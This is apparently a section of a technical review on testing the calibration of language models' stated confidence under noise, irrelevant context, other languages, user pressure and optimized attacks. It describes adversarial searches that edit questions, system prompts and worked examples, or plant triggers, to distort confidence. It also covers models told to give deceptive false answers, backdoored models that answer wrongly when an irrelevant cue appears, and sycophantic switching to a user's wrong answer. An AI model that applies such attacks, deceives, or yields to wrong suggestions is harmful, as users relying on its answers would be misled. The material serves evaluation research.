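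Even a small loss of accuracy can matter to a service that accepts answers above a fixed confidence. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tests models that choose a decision from a short message. For one of them, Jev 1.13, typing errors and other noise in 10% to 20% of the words lowered accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points on average. The researchers also used clean messages to choose confidence thresholds meant to guarantee 95% reliability. The thresholds achieved this on new clean messages for every system tested, but failed to on noisy ones. The obvious precaution is to choose the threshold using messages with as many errors as real users make.

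Neither experiment used stated confidence, so they are more useful for designing a test than for predicting its result. Most of the evidence on how typing errors affect stated confidence comes from attacks that search for the most damaging errors, which a later section covers.

### Surrounding text

Irrelevant text, such as two pages of Shakespeare before an algebra problem, is a useful test because it clearly shouldn't affect how sure a model is of its solution. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) found that it did affect Qwen3-32B's confidence on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

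The researchers first had the model reason through each problem. They then cut off the last 64 tokens of the reasoning, put the rest after different surrounding text, and added a sentence in which the model rated its confidence in the partial solution. The reasoning was identical each time, so a change in confidence could not be due to a different answer or argument. The model chose from ten phrases in one version and gave a number from 0 to 99 in another. Since it nearly always chose one of the top two values, the researchers counted how often it chose the highest. The table gives the results for reasoning originally written without any extra text.

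| Text around the problem | Chose "Almost certain" | Chose 99 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 85.9% |
| 128 tokens of Shakespeare | 68.0% | 88.4% |
| 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| An earlier, unrelated problem | 78.4% | 88.8% |

Irrelevant text made the model more confident in both formats, and longer text had a larger effect. This is good evidence that irrelevant context affects stated confidence, but only weak evidence of a large change, because the ratings moved between neighboring levels. Moving 28% of the ratings from the second-highest phrase (80–90%) to the highest (90–100%) raises average confidence by about 3 points. Moving 4.5% of the numerical ratings from 98 to 99 raises the average by about 0.05 points, too little for a user to notice.

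In ordinary use, the surrounding text also changes the reasoning. Reasoning written after a long passage of Shakespeare was shorter and contained fewer checks. When the model rated this reasoning without the Shakespeare, it chose "Almost certain" 41.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% for its normal reasoning. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare included, it did so 85.4% of the time. The model could apparently tell that the reasoning was weaker, but only when the irrelevant text was removed.

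Accuracy tends to fall in these conditions. Rodionov and colleagues put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare before each problem in a set of olympiad problems. Accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0% for gpt-oss-120b, from 74.5% to 67.8% for Qwen3.5-27B, and from 82.8% to 80.3% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Replacing Shakespeare with mathematical proofs gave much the same results for the first two models. Higher confidence with lower accuracy would mean worse calibration, but the researchers didn't measure calibration, and the confidence and accuracy results come from different models and problems. Asking the newer models for their confidence in each finished answer would show whether their calibration worsens, and would take little extra work.

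Relevant text should raise confidence, but only as far as it raises accuracy. *Look It Up* reports that web search made models overconfident, raising ECE from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures don't fit the paper's accuracy results. GPT-5 got 90.7% of the questions right with web search, so stating 100% confidence every time would have given it an ECE of only 0.093. Claude's would have been 0.132. Either the models were often underconfident, or the calibration and accuracy figures cover different questions, or one set is wrong. The claim that search inflates confidence is plausible, but it needs a better test.

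### Other languages

Translating a question preserves its meaning, but it can make the question harder for a model that has seen less text in the new language. A test in another language therefore has to measure changes in confidence and accuracy separately. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in both English and Swahili, but gets 85% of the questions right in English and 65% in Swahili. Its confidence is the same in both languages, but it is 5 points too high in English and 25 points too high in Swahili.

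Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared seven languages on multiple-choice questions and found that models were better calibrated in English than in the others, however confidence was measured. Token probabilities were the best calibrated measure, followed by agreement between repeated answers, confidence expressed in phrases, and finally stated numbers. Older studies summarized in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) found larger calibration errors in languages with little training text and in languages very different from English.

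Comparing the same questions across languages shows what users of each language would get, but not whether the language itself affects confidence, since the model may know less in some languages. To test that, the tester can use questions that are similarly difficult for the model in each language, as in Grimbly's study of African languages, or keep the question and answer in one language and translate only the elicitation prompt. The second method is easier, and if the translation is good, any change in confidence comes from the wording of that prompt.

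Numbers are safer than phrases for this test. Terranova and colleagues argue that speakers of different languages interpret hedges differently, so the nearest translation of "fairly sure" may suggest a different probability. If a tester assigned 75% to the phrase in every language, two models with the same stated confidence could score as equally calibrated while giving their readers quite different impressions.

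## Testing with suggestions, criticism and instructions

A user can disagree with a model, challenge its answer or tell it how confident to be without giving any evidence about the question. Another person's opinion can still be a good reason to become less confident, so the tester first has to work out how much the model's confidence should change.

### How much an opinion should count

Suppose a model is 90% confident that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, and the only other possibility is 1871. A user then says it was 1871. At first the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of 1869, and Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

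new odds = old odds × P(user says 1871 if 1869 is right) / P(user says 1871 if 1871 is right)

If such users are right 60% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the model's, the fraction is 0.4/0.6. The odds fall to 6 to 1, so confidence in 1869 should fall to 86%.

| How often such users are right | Confidence in 1869 if the user disagrees | Confidence in 1869 if the user agrees |
|---|---|---|
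| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 60% | 86% | 93% |
| 90% | 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 8% | 99.9% |

A claim of expertise, such as "I'm a maritime historian", should lower the model's confidence in the answer 1869 further, provided that people who write this usually are historians and know the date.

"Are you sure?" offers no alternative answer, but it can carry some information. If people ask it after 30% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, a model that was 90% confident should drop to 86%. A drop to 50% would make sense only if people were nine times as likely to ask after a wrong answer. Asking again should add very little, since the same person repeating a doubt isn't new evidence.

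When a tester adds "Are you sure?" to every question, the challenge carries no information, but the model has no way to detect that, so a small drop in its stated confidence is not a fault. The tester can reduce the ambiguity by stating in the prompt how often the person challenging the answer is right, then comparing the change in confidence with the change Bayes' rule gives.

A request to be cautious or certain is different because it is not evidence about when the canal opened. It may reasonably change whether the model gives a doubtful answer, but it should not change the probability the model assigns to 1869.

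### First answers and criticism

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran and colleagues (2025) studied how Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview revise their confidence. Their design uses the fact that a model, unlike a person, can rate its confidence without any memory of its first judgment.

Kumaran and colleagues found two biases. Choosing an answer made the models more confident in it and less likely to change it. The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answer, compared with advice that agreed with it, which the researchers describe as a departure from optimal Bayesian reasoning.

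A tester could detect the second bias by comparing how much a user's disagreement and agreement change the model's confidence. Suppose disagreement lowers it from 90% to 60%, while agreement from the same user raises it only to 92%. The drop would be right if the user were correct 86% of the time, but the rise would be right only if the user were correct 56% of the time. The same user can't have both accuracy rates, so the model is overweighting the criticism.

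The two biases work in opposite directions, so they can partly cancel out. A model might lower its confidence by about the right amount after criticism because it started too high and then overreacted. A test that only measures the change after "I think you're wrong" would miss this. The tester also needs runs where the advice agrees with the model's answer, and runs where the model isn't shown which answer it chose.

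*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a related effect in six open models, which gave up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers that appeared to come from a user. The model has the same knowledge about 1869 whoever the answer is attributed to, so attribution alone is a poor reason for a large difference. A tester who pastes an answer into a new prompt therefore has to keep its label the same throughout. Otherwise, the effect of changing "your previous answer" to "the user's answer" could be mistaken for an effect of the criticism.

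Giving the model a role can have a similar effect. Xu, Wen and colleagues, in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, had Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o answer as an expert, as a layman, or as people of different races, genders and ages. The models' confidence followed stereotypes about these groups. Because these roles were assigned to the model, the effect of a user claiming expertise needs a separate test.

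### Wrong suggestions

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user against the evidence. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) measured it in five models that reason about images: Grok 4.2 Reasoning, Mistral Small 4, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The questions covered clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and social stereotypes.

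The researchers kept only the questions that a model first answered correctly, then had a user suggest a particular wrong answer. They put the suggestion either in a fresh prompt with the question or in a second turn, after the model had written out its reasoning and answer. The table shows the average rate at which the five models switched to the user's answer.

| Form of the suggestion | With the question | In a second turn |
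|---|---|---|
| Plain statement of the wrong answer | 57.9% | 51.7% |
| Claimed authority | 45.1% | 34.8% |
| Claim that other people agree | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| User's belief | 30.2% | 32.6% |
| User's strong conviction | 24.0% | 23.8% |

This order is hard to defend on Bayesian grounds. An expert's opinion should usually count for more than an unsupported statement, yet the plain statement had the largest effect. The models may have treated it as a fact supplied with the problem, whereas "I'm convinced that..." marked the claim as an opinion. Changing the type of suggestion mattered more than rewording it, as the spread between types was 2.1 times the spread between paraphrases of one type.

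The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Grok switched answers on 36.9% of questions in the first setting and 10.8% in the second, while Claude went from 40.1% to 51.2%. Seeing its own first answer seems to have made one model less likely to switch, but not the other.

The test has no cases where the user is right, so a model that ignored every correction would get a perfect score. A fuller test would include right and wrong suggestions after both right and wrong first answers. It would also measure how often answers change when the question is repeated without any suggestion. On a yes-or-no question about a pathology image, any change of answer matches the user's suggestion.

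Islam and colleagues scored the answers and the reasoning, but not stated confidence. Measuring confidence would distinguish failures that look identical in the table. Suppose two models each switch to a wrong answer on 40% of questions, one stating 55% confidence in its new answers and the other 95%. A service that accepts only answers above 80% would reject the first model's wrong answers but accept the second's. Measuring confidence would also show when a model keeps its answer but its confidence drops from 95% to 60%, which a count of switches misses.

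When a model switches answers, the tester can still check the change against Bayes' rule. If the model states 90% confidence in 1869 and then, after the user suggests 1871, states 95% confidence in 1871, its confidence in 1869 has fallen to at most 5%. That would be reasonable only if the user were right more than 99% of the time.

### Telling the model how sure to be

Obadinma and Zhu tested 12 phrases about confidence, including "I'm 50% Confident", "Please provide a low confidence score" and "Be overconfident". They added each phrase to the user's question in one experiment and to the system prompt in another. The table gives average stated confidence when the models answered without step-by-step reasoning.

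| Phrase | Llama-3-8B, in question | Llama-3-8B, in system prompt | GPT-3.5-turbo, in question | GPT-3.5-turbo, in system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% | 95% | 95% |
| I'm 0% confident | 22% | 73% | 69% | 95% |
| I'm 25% confident | 33% | 62% | 32% | 92% |
| I'm 50% confident | 52% | 73% | 53% | 91% |
| I'm 75% confident | 75% | 83% | 75% | 90% |
| I'm 100% confident | 98% | 90% | 100% | 97% |
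| Please provide a low confidence score | 26% | 37% | 32% | 66% |

When the phrase came with the question, both models largely copied the figure as their own confidence. This is a serious failure if the user was describing their own uncertainty, because a user who is 50% sure of something unspecified has given the model no reason to halve its confidence.

These changes are much larger than those from incidental edits. Across the 12 phrases and four elicitation procedures, the phrases that lowered confidence did so by an average of 21.0 points for Llama and 26.8 points for GPT-3.5. The phrases that raised it did so by only 6.7 and 6.5 points, because confidence was already near its maximum. The AdvGLUE edits to movie reviews, which aim to change answers, moved average confidence by at most 5 points. Even a search for the most damaging synonyms, word swaps and deletions in questions lowered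 it by only 7.6 points on average.

Reasoning step by step weakened the copying. Llama's average stated confidence was then 83%, 73%, 77% and 96% with the phrases for 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, respectively. The phrase "I'm 0% confident" left the average at 89%, although the stated confidence changed on 54% of the questions.

Phrases in the system prompt had less effect, particularly on GPT-3.5. Obadinma and Zhu suggest that the models mostly ignored them as irrelevant to the task. That may be true of "I'm 50% confident", which makes little sense as an instruction from a service's operator. But GPT-3.5 lowered its score by 29 points when asked for a low one, so it didn't ignore the system prompt altogether.

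The phrases also changed answers, but some of those results look unreliable. Llama's published flip rates with step-by-step reasoning are consistent with only 11 correct answers out of 200. Guessing on four-option questions would get about 50 right, so the program may have parsed Llama's answers incorrectly.

Whether a model fails by obeying an order to change its stated confidence depends on who gives the order. If a company asks for low scores and gets them, the company is responsible, although the scores are no longer probabilities. Obedience is more worrying when the order comes from a user who wants an answer to pass a check, or from a document that the model is reading. A tester should therefore report results for direct orders separately from those for suggestions and rewordings, and say which part of the prompt contained each order.

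### Belief and commitment

An instruction to sound certain may have less effect if the elicitation prompt asks specifically about truth. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely each answer was to be factually correct ("belief") and how firmly the model could defend it if challenged ("commitment"). The model chose one of ten categories for each question, and the researchers converted these to midpoints from 5% to 95%.

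They used five system prompts:

- Neutral: answer the question.
- Persuasive: give the correct answer as persuasively as possible.
- Plain falsehood: give an incorrect answer, without making it sound authoritative.
- Credible falsehood: give an incorrect answer that appears honest.
- Inflated falsehood: do the same with maximum certainty, and report the highest confidence the model can justify.

A smaller model, GPT-5 Nano, read the reasoning and answers and flagged the deceptive ones. The table shows average commitment followed by average belief in the flagged answers to questions from MASK, a test of honesty.

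| System prompt | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain falsehood | 35%, 8% | 29%, 6% | 34%, 9% |
| Credible falsehood | 44%, 8% | 52%, 5% | 38%, 9% |
| Inflated falsehood | 70%, 6% | 67%, 5% | 59%, 11% |

The demand for maximum certainty raised commitment for all three models on all three question sets, but average belief never changed by more than 3.5 points. When Asad and colleagues showed the models the same false answers in a fresh prompt, without the instruction to lie, belief mostly stayed low. On a set of ethical dilemmas, for example, Qwen and GPT-OSS still assigned the false answers a belief of about 5%.

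These results don't show that asking about truth makes the number immune to instructions. The models had deliberately written false answers, so they had little doubt that the answers were false, and many of the ratings were already near the 5% minimum. The persuasive prompt, which didn't ask for a falsehood, had a larger effect. It raised Qwen's belief in flagged MASK answers by 12 points, about as much as it raised commitment. A stronger test would check whether a demand for certainty changes the ratings of answers that the model honestly considers 60% likely.

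Models can also give false answers high belief ratings. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever an irrelevant cue, such as a female name, appeared. Versions of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-72B gave their false answers average belief ratings of 84% and 87%, respectively. Nobody had told them to lie, and these ratings were similar to those they gave correct answers.

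### What the number follows

A model's stated confidence may follow its willingness to commit to an answer more closely than it follows the answer's correctness. Kumaran tested this in June 2026, in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. A model answered a question, then rated its confidence in a separate call. In another call, it saw the question and its answer, but not its confidence rating, and chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain.

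For each model and question set, Kumaran calculated two AUROCs from the same confidence figures. One was the usual AUROC for correctness, and the other measured how well confidence separated committed answers from abstentions. The gap is the second minus the first:

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

Kumaran did the same with the token probability of the chosen option, after rescaling it on separate questions to improve its calibration. The table gives the gaps for four models that answered without reasoning. SimpleQA here is a set of factual questions, each with four answer options.

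| Model and question set | Stated as a phrase | Stated as a number | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
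| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

Stated confidence usually predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.84 for the decision and 0.60 for correctness. Gemma 4's gap of −0.01 on that dataset is uninformative because nearly 99% of its stated confidence values were 100. Token probabilities showed no consistent gap between the two AUROCs.

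The pattern also held for four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning switched on. Across four question sets, including Humanity's Last Exam, the gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 cases, with a median of 0.16. Token probabilities are a weaker comparison for these models, because a model that has finished reasoning has usually settled on its answer. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of the seven cases where Kumaran had both.

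The experiment's standard prompt also warned that some questions had no correct option and advised the model to be "safe" rather than "sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 72% of SimpleQA questions with this warning and 35% without it. Its stated confidence was the same in both cases because it came from an earlier call. The gaps remained after Kumaran removed the warning, with medians of 0.16 for phrases and 0.20 for numbers.

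### Whether abstention is only a threshold

A gap doesn't by itself show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. For the ten answers scored earlier, confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.69. If the model committed to the eight answers at 90% or above and abstained on the two at 70%, confidence would predict that decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The gap would be 0.31 even if each figure were the model's honest estimate of being right.

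The strictest version of this explanation doesn't fit the results. If a model abstained exactly when its stated confidence was below some cutoff, the AUROC for the decision would be 1, but the highest value among the models without reasoning was 0.88. A looser version, with some randomness in the decision, could still be right.

Kumaran tried to rule it out by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability could explain:

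stated confidence = α + β × token probability + residual

The residual is what remains after fitting α and β. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual would predict neither correctness nor the decision. For confidence stated as a phrase, the residual's median AUROC was 0.49 for correctness, no better than guessing, but 0.64 for the decision. The residual predicted the decision in all eight combinations of model and question set. When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from token probability, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

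This argument has a gap, because a plain threshold would produce the same pattern that Kumaran reports. If the model abstains when its noisy estimate is low, the noise helps determine the decision, so the residual should predict the decision. Suppose an estimate is the sum of a truth signal and unrelated noise, both normally distributed with the same spread, and the model abstains on the lower half of estimates. Subtracting the truth signal leaves only the noise, which predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.50 (chance) and the decision with an AUROC of 0.83.

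The residual analysis does rule out noise that affects only the stated confidence. The model didn't see that figure when it decided whether to answer, so both calls must have drawn on some shared assessment of the answer, part of which has little to do with correctness. Kumaran calls this assessment readiness to commit. It could also be a poor estimate of correctness that the model uses sensibly, by abstaining when the answer looks doubtful.

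Kumaran then looked for this assessment in Gemma 4's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A simple classifier used the activations from just after the answer, before the model received the request to commit or abstain. It predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for whether the answer was correct.

To test for a causal effect, Kumaran took the average difference in activations between the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest, then removed the part shared with token probability. Kumaran added the remaining pattern to Gemma 4's activations while the model was deciding whether to answer. Pushing the activations toward low confidence made the model abstain more often. Pushing them toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only 15% of questions before the intervention.

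This is good evidence that something linked to stated confidence influences the decision to abstain, but the same result would be expected if the model applied a threshold, since lowering an internal estimate should cause more abstentions. The part specific to token probability also shifted the decision. A more direct test would vary the penalty for a wrong answer while keeping the questions and answers fixed. If the model is applying a threshold, a higher penalty should make it abstain first on the answers it is least confident in, and its stated confidence should stay the same.

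## Testing with optimized attacks

Instead of writing edits by hand, a tester can have a program search for the ones that distort stated confidence most. Obadinma and Zhu built such a search and presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. For an original text X and an altered text X̂, its objective is:

minimize confidence(X̂), subject to similarity(X, X̂) > 0.8

The attack measures similarity with the embedding comparison described earlier, so it will accept some edits that change the meaning. Its objective also doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so lowering confidence in a wrong answer counts as a success even though it helps the user.

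### Who could alter the prompt

The person asking the question has little reason to run this attack, since they could ask for a lower number. Obadinma and Zhu are more concerned about someone who can change text before it reaches the model. Their example is a lawyer who uses a model to find relevant past cases and examines only those above a confidence threshold. An opponent with access to the database could edit the relevant cases so that they score below the threshold. An attacker could also leave altered worked examples where a developer will find and use them, or supply a system prompt with extra text.

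The attacker needs to query the same model many times, because the model's stated confidence guides the search. The attacker doesn't need token probabilities or access to the model's internals.

### How the search edits words

Two of the four editing attacks adapt older programs called TextFooler and TextBugger. Both first delete each word in turn to see how far confidence falls, then edit the words, starting with those whose deletion lowered confidence most. The TextFooler version tries several synonyms for a word and keeps the one that gives the lowest confidence. The TextBugger version makes one random change to each word, such as inserting a space, swapping letters or using a look-alike character.

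The third attack goes through the text without ranking the words. It randomly chooses whether to replace each word with a synonym, swap it with a neighbor or delete it. The fourth adds typing errors to about 10% of the characters, in up to 25 rounds.

As printed, most of these searches accept any edit that gives lower confidence than the original prompt, even if an earlier edit lowered it more. If one edit lowered confidence from 90% to 60%, the search could then accept another that raised it to 85%. The reported drops may therefore be smaller than the largest ones the search found.

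Obadinma and Zhu attacked 200 questions each from MedMCQA, TruthfulQA and StrategyQA. They tested each attack on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo with the four elicitation procedures compared earlier, giving 24 combinations of dataset, model and procedure.

### Edits to the question

Replacing words with synonyms lowered confidence by an average of 5.8 points, and the attack that substitutes, swaps or removes words lowered it by 7.6. These averages include many questions on which the search found no wording that lowered confidence. Synonyms lowered confidence on 29% of questions, by an average of 18.5 points, and the other attack lowered it on 43%, by an average of 17.6 points. A typical affected answer might go from 90% to 72%.

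The elicitation procedure made a large difference. The table averages the published drops over both models and all three question sets.

| Procedure | Synonyms | Substitute, swap or remove |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.5 points | 5.3 points |
| Chain of thought | 2.0 points | 4.3 points |
| Confidence per step | 11.7 points | 13.4 points |
| Average of three | 5.9 points | 7.6 points |

Confidence per step can vary more and reacts strongly to a single low rating. Confidence averaged over three replies fell further than confidence from a single chain of thought, even though averaging should make it steadier. Some of the extra drop is probably due to chance, since these replies were random and the search keeps low readings.

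Much of the drop in the first row comes from Llama on StrategyQA, where average confidence was 43% before any attack. That is odd for true-or-false questions, because a model should give the other answer when its confidence in one is below 50%. Llama's stated confidence may sometimes have been the probability that the claim was true, rather than that its answer was right.

The models' stated confidence clusters near the top of the scale, and this saturation limits the effect of these attacks. Even under attack, the models rarely stated less than 50%. Obadinma and Zhu looked for the source of this pattern in ordinary text. Percentages in exam passages and Wikipedia articles vary widely, but those in Reddit phrases like "90% sure" also cluster near the top, so the models may have learned the pattern from people.

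Several changes to the setup made little difference. When the models chose from seven phrases instead of giving a number, the four attacks lowered average confidence on TruthfulQA by about 6 points for each model. When the models were asked for their confidence in a separate turn, it still fell by an average of 8.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for GPT-3.5. The second prompt presumably still contained the altered question.

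Halving the similarity limit to 0.4 on MedMCQA added at most 2.6 points to the drop in seven of the eight combinations of model and attack. In the eighth, Llama with typing errors, the drop grew from about 5 points to 14, so the original limit was evidently limiting the effect of that attack.

Results for two larger models were mixed. Under the substitute, swap or remove attack, Llama-3-70B's average confidence fell by 4.7 points, compared with 10.2 for the 8-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o's fell by 5.8 points, slightly more than GPT-3.5's 5.1. The paper reports 6.6 for GPT-4o, but its detailed results average 5.8, and its summary table swaps GPT-4o's results for the two attacks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a tester would have to rerun these attacks before drawing conclusions about current reasoning models.

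### Edits to the system prompt and the worked example

Obadinma and Zhu also attacked the system prompt and the worked example, but only with the direct and chain-of-thought procedures. Their averages for edits to questions cover all four procedures, including per-step confidence, which is fragile. Comparing the published averages therefore understates how much more the system prompt and worked example matter. The table uses only the direct and chain-of-thought procedures throughout.

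| Attack | Question | System prompt | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 2.8 points | 5.9 points | 4.5 points |
| TextBugger edits | 3.5 points | 6.2 points | 5.0 points |
| Substitute, swap or remove | 4.8 points | 11.2 points | 9.0 points |

A longer text gives the search more chances. In the third row, successful attacks took about 58 attempts on the system prompt, compared with 9 on questions when all four procedures are included. The system prompt also explains what the confidence figure means and how to format it, so deleting words from it can change the task. The program searches for edits one question at a time, so each question can end up with its own altered system prompt, whereas a real service would normally use one system prompt for everyone.

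The 11.2-point average drop is mostly due to Llama with chain of thought. Its confidence fell by 25, 21 and 41 points on the three question sets, while the other nine combinations fell by about 5 points on average. The program replaces missing confidence figures with the chance level, which could explain part of Llama's drop but not all of it. On StrategyQA, average confidence in the affected answers fell 65 points, from 92% to about 27%, well below the 50% that the program assigns to a missing figure.

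### One text for every question

The other family of attacks looks for a trigger, a single piece of text that lowers the model's confidence on any question when added to the system prompt. The search uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a group of candidate triggers by combining and altering the best ones.

The program starts with 20 candidates, each made of 20 words chosen at random from a list of about 2,000 related to uncertainty. It tests each candidate on 12 random questions with each elicitation procedure, then keeps the four that lower confidence most. It fills the remaining places by joining parts of successful candidates and replacing some of their words at random. After 20 to 50 generations, it tests the survivors on 200 questions and picks the best. The search takes roughly 36,000 to 65,000 model calls by the paper's formula, but the attacker can then reuse the trigger without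 searching again.

Obadinma and Zhu tested the triggers on questions they hadn't used in the search. This makes the trigger results more trustworthy than those for edited questions, where the search and the measurement used the same questions.

On Llama, the triggers lowered average confidence by 10.3 points, compared with 0.3 for 20 random words from the same list. On GPT-3.5, they lowered it by 1.6 points, compared with 0.8 for random words. The largest drop was 29.5 points, for Llama with chain of thought on TruthfulQA. Confidence fell by about 25 points in two other Llama combinations of procedure and dataset, and by an average of 4.9 points in the remaining nine, so a trigger that works well with one procedure may do little with another.

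A second version of the search produces natural sentences. It starts with sentences that GPT-4 wrote to encourage low confidence indirectly, then has GPT-4 combine and rephrase the best ones. These sentences lowered average confidence by 3.4 points on Llama and 6.7 on GPT-3.5, with a maximum of 16.7. They also worked on new subjects. A text optimized for GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA lowered confidence by 8.2 points there, 9.3 on StrategyQA and 5.6 on MedMCQA.

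These optimized sentences already hint that the model should be unsure, so a plain request for a low score is a better control than random words. Adding this request to the system prompt lowered GPT-3.5's confidence by 15 to 29 points, depending on the elicitation procedure, while the optimized sentences lowered it by 4 to 13 points on TruthfulQA. The advantage of the optimized sentences is therefore that an operator may not notice them.

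### What the controls show

The AdvGLUE edits to movie reviews changed average confidence by at most 5 points. Obadinma and Zhu take this as a sign that stated confidence is generally robust to edits that don't target it, but GPT-3.5's results suggest otherwise. Its accuracy fell from 100% on the original reviews to about 86% on the edited ones, while its confidence fell by only 2 to 5 points and so did not reflect most of the drop in accuracy.

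In another control, they deleted words from each question, starting with the most important. Average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original value even when most of the question was gone, while the answers changed more and more often. This supports their conclusion that a large drop in confidence usually takes a deliberate search. The stable confidence is also a failure, because a model should be much less sure of its answer when it can no longer read the question, even if it can still see the answer options.

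They also tested whether the final confidence depends on the ratings of individual reasoning steps. They hid or randomized half of the step ratings in a reply, then had the model finish the reply. Randomizing the ratings lowered the final confidence by at most 10 to 20 points on average, and hiding them lowered it by 30 to 40 points in the most extreme cases. The paper calls these effects minor, but that seems to understate them. If all the ratings were 90%, replacing half of them with random figures averaging 50% would lower their mean by only 20 points.

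The random-word control matters most for the claim that triggers change answers. On Llama, the optimized triggers changed 55.9% of right answers, and random words changed 45.2%. For wrong answers, the rates were 62.4% and 62.0%. Most of these changes would probably have happened with any 20 random words in the system prompt, so the search for triggers probably added little. On GPT-3.5, the triggers changed 6.9% of right answers and random words changed 5.9%.

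### Flip rates that are hard to believe

Obadinma and Zhu report that some attacks changed 100% of a model's right answers. One was the typing-error attack on Llama with chain of thought on TruthfulQA, but the published percentages for that case are consistent with only 7 right answers out of 200. The percentages for the direct procedure on the same set are consistent with 126 right answers.

Step-by-step reasoning is very unlikely to have reduced accuracy from 63% to 3.5%, so the program probably misread many of Llama's answers, as it may have done in the test of phrases about confidence. The confidence figures look more reliable, because a missing figure would have counted as 25% and the average was 87%.

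The largest trigger result comes from the same combination of model, procedure and question set. Its flip rates are consistent with 11 right answers out of 200. But the natural-sentence version of the attack reportedly changed 1.3% of right answers for that combination, which would require at least 75 right answers. The two experiments evidently read or graded the answers differently.

This makes the replies worth checking, though it doesn't prove that the 29.5-point drop is wrong. Odd text in a system prompt could make a model abandon the required format, and each missing confidence figure would then look like a drop of about 60 points. In the editing attacks, the program also accepts a version with no readable confidence if the answer has changed, so a broken reply could count as a success. Obadinma and Zhu describe missing answers and figures as rare. Reporting the parse rate before and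 after each attack would show whether they affected the results.

### Lower confidence in the same answer

The searches stop when the answer changes, so some of the reported drops compare confidence in two different answers. To separate the drop in confidence from the change of answer, Obadinma and Zhu reran the substitute, swap or remove attack and rejected every edit that changed the answer.

| Model | Average drop, answer may change | Average drop, answer must stay the same |
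|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.2 points | 9.2 points |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.1 points | 5.0 points |

The drops hardly shrank. This is the paper's best evidence that stated confidence is itself vulnerable, because a changed answer can't explain the drops.

Another appendix seems to show the opposite, but it relies on two figures that probably aren't comparable. For Llama under the synonym attack on TruthfulQA, it reports that confidence dropped by 0.2 points when the answer stayed the same and by 19.3 points overall. The 19.3 covers only questions whose confidence fell, while a figure as small as 0.2 must also include the many questions whose confidence didn't change. Averaged over all questions, the drop was 1.4 points. Confidence did fall more when the answer changed, but the difference is far smaller than the appendix suggests.

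### Effects on calibration

An attack that lowers an overconfident model's stated confidence can improve its calibration. Obadinma and Zhu computed expected calibration error (ECE) before and after two attacks on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. ECE rose in 16 of 24 comparisons for GPT-4o and in 10 of 24 for Llama. They attribute the mixed results for Llama to its overconfidence.

They also say that the attacks make models noticeably underconfident, but the clearest increase in ECE came from overconfidence. On MedMCQA with chain of thought, the substitute, swap or remove attack raised GPT-4o's ECE from 0.097 to 0.229, while its average confidence fell only from 91.8% to 89.5%.

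Accuracy fell much further than confidence did. GPT-4o originally answered about 165 of the 200 questions correctly. The attack changed about 40 of those answers and 19 of the wrong ones. Even if all 19 had become correct, accuracy would have fallen from about 82% to 72%. The attack therefore made the model more overconfident, although it was designed to lower the model's stated confidence.

The average drop in confidence doesn't show whether an attack affects right and wrong answers differently, so a tester also needs to report results for each separately. A drop from 90% to 60% is harmful when the answer is right but useful when it is wrong. If confidence fell by the same amount for both, a service could correct for the shift by lowering its confidence threshold.

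### Disagreement with token probabilities

Obadinma and Zhu also compared Llama-3-8B's stated confidence with the token probability of its chosen option. On StrategyQA, the attacks lowered average stated confidence from 43% to between 20% and 27%, but the token probability stayed between 92% and 96%.

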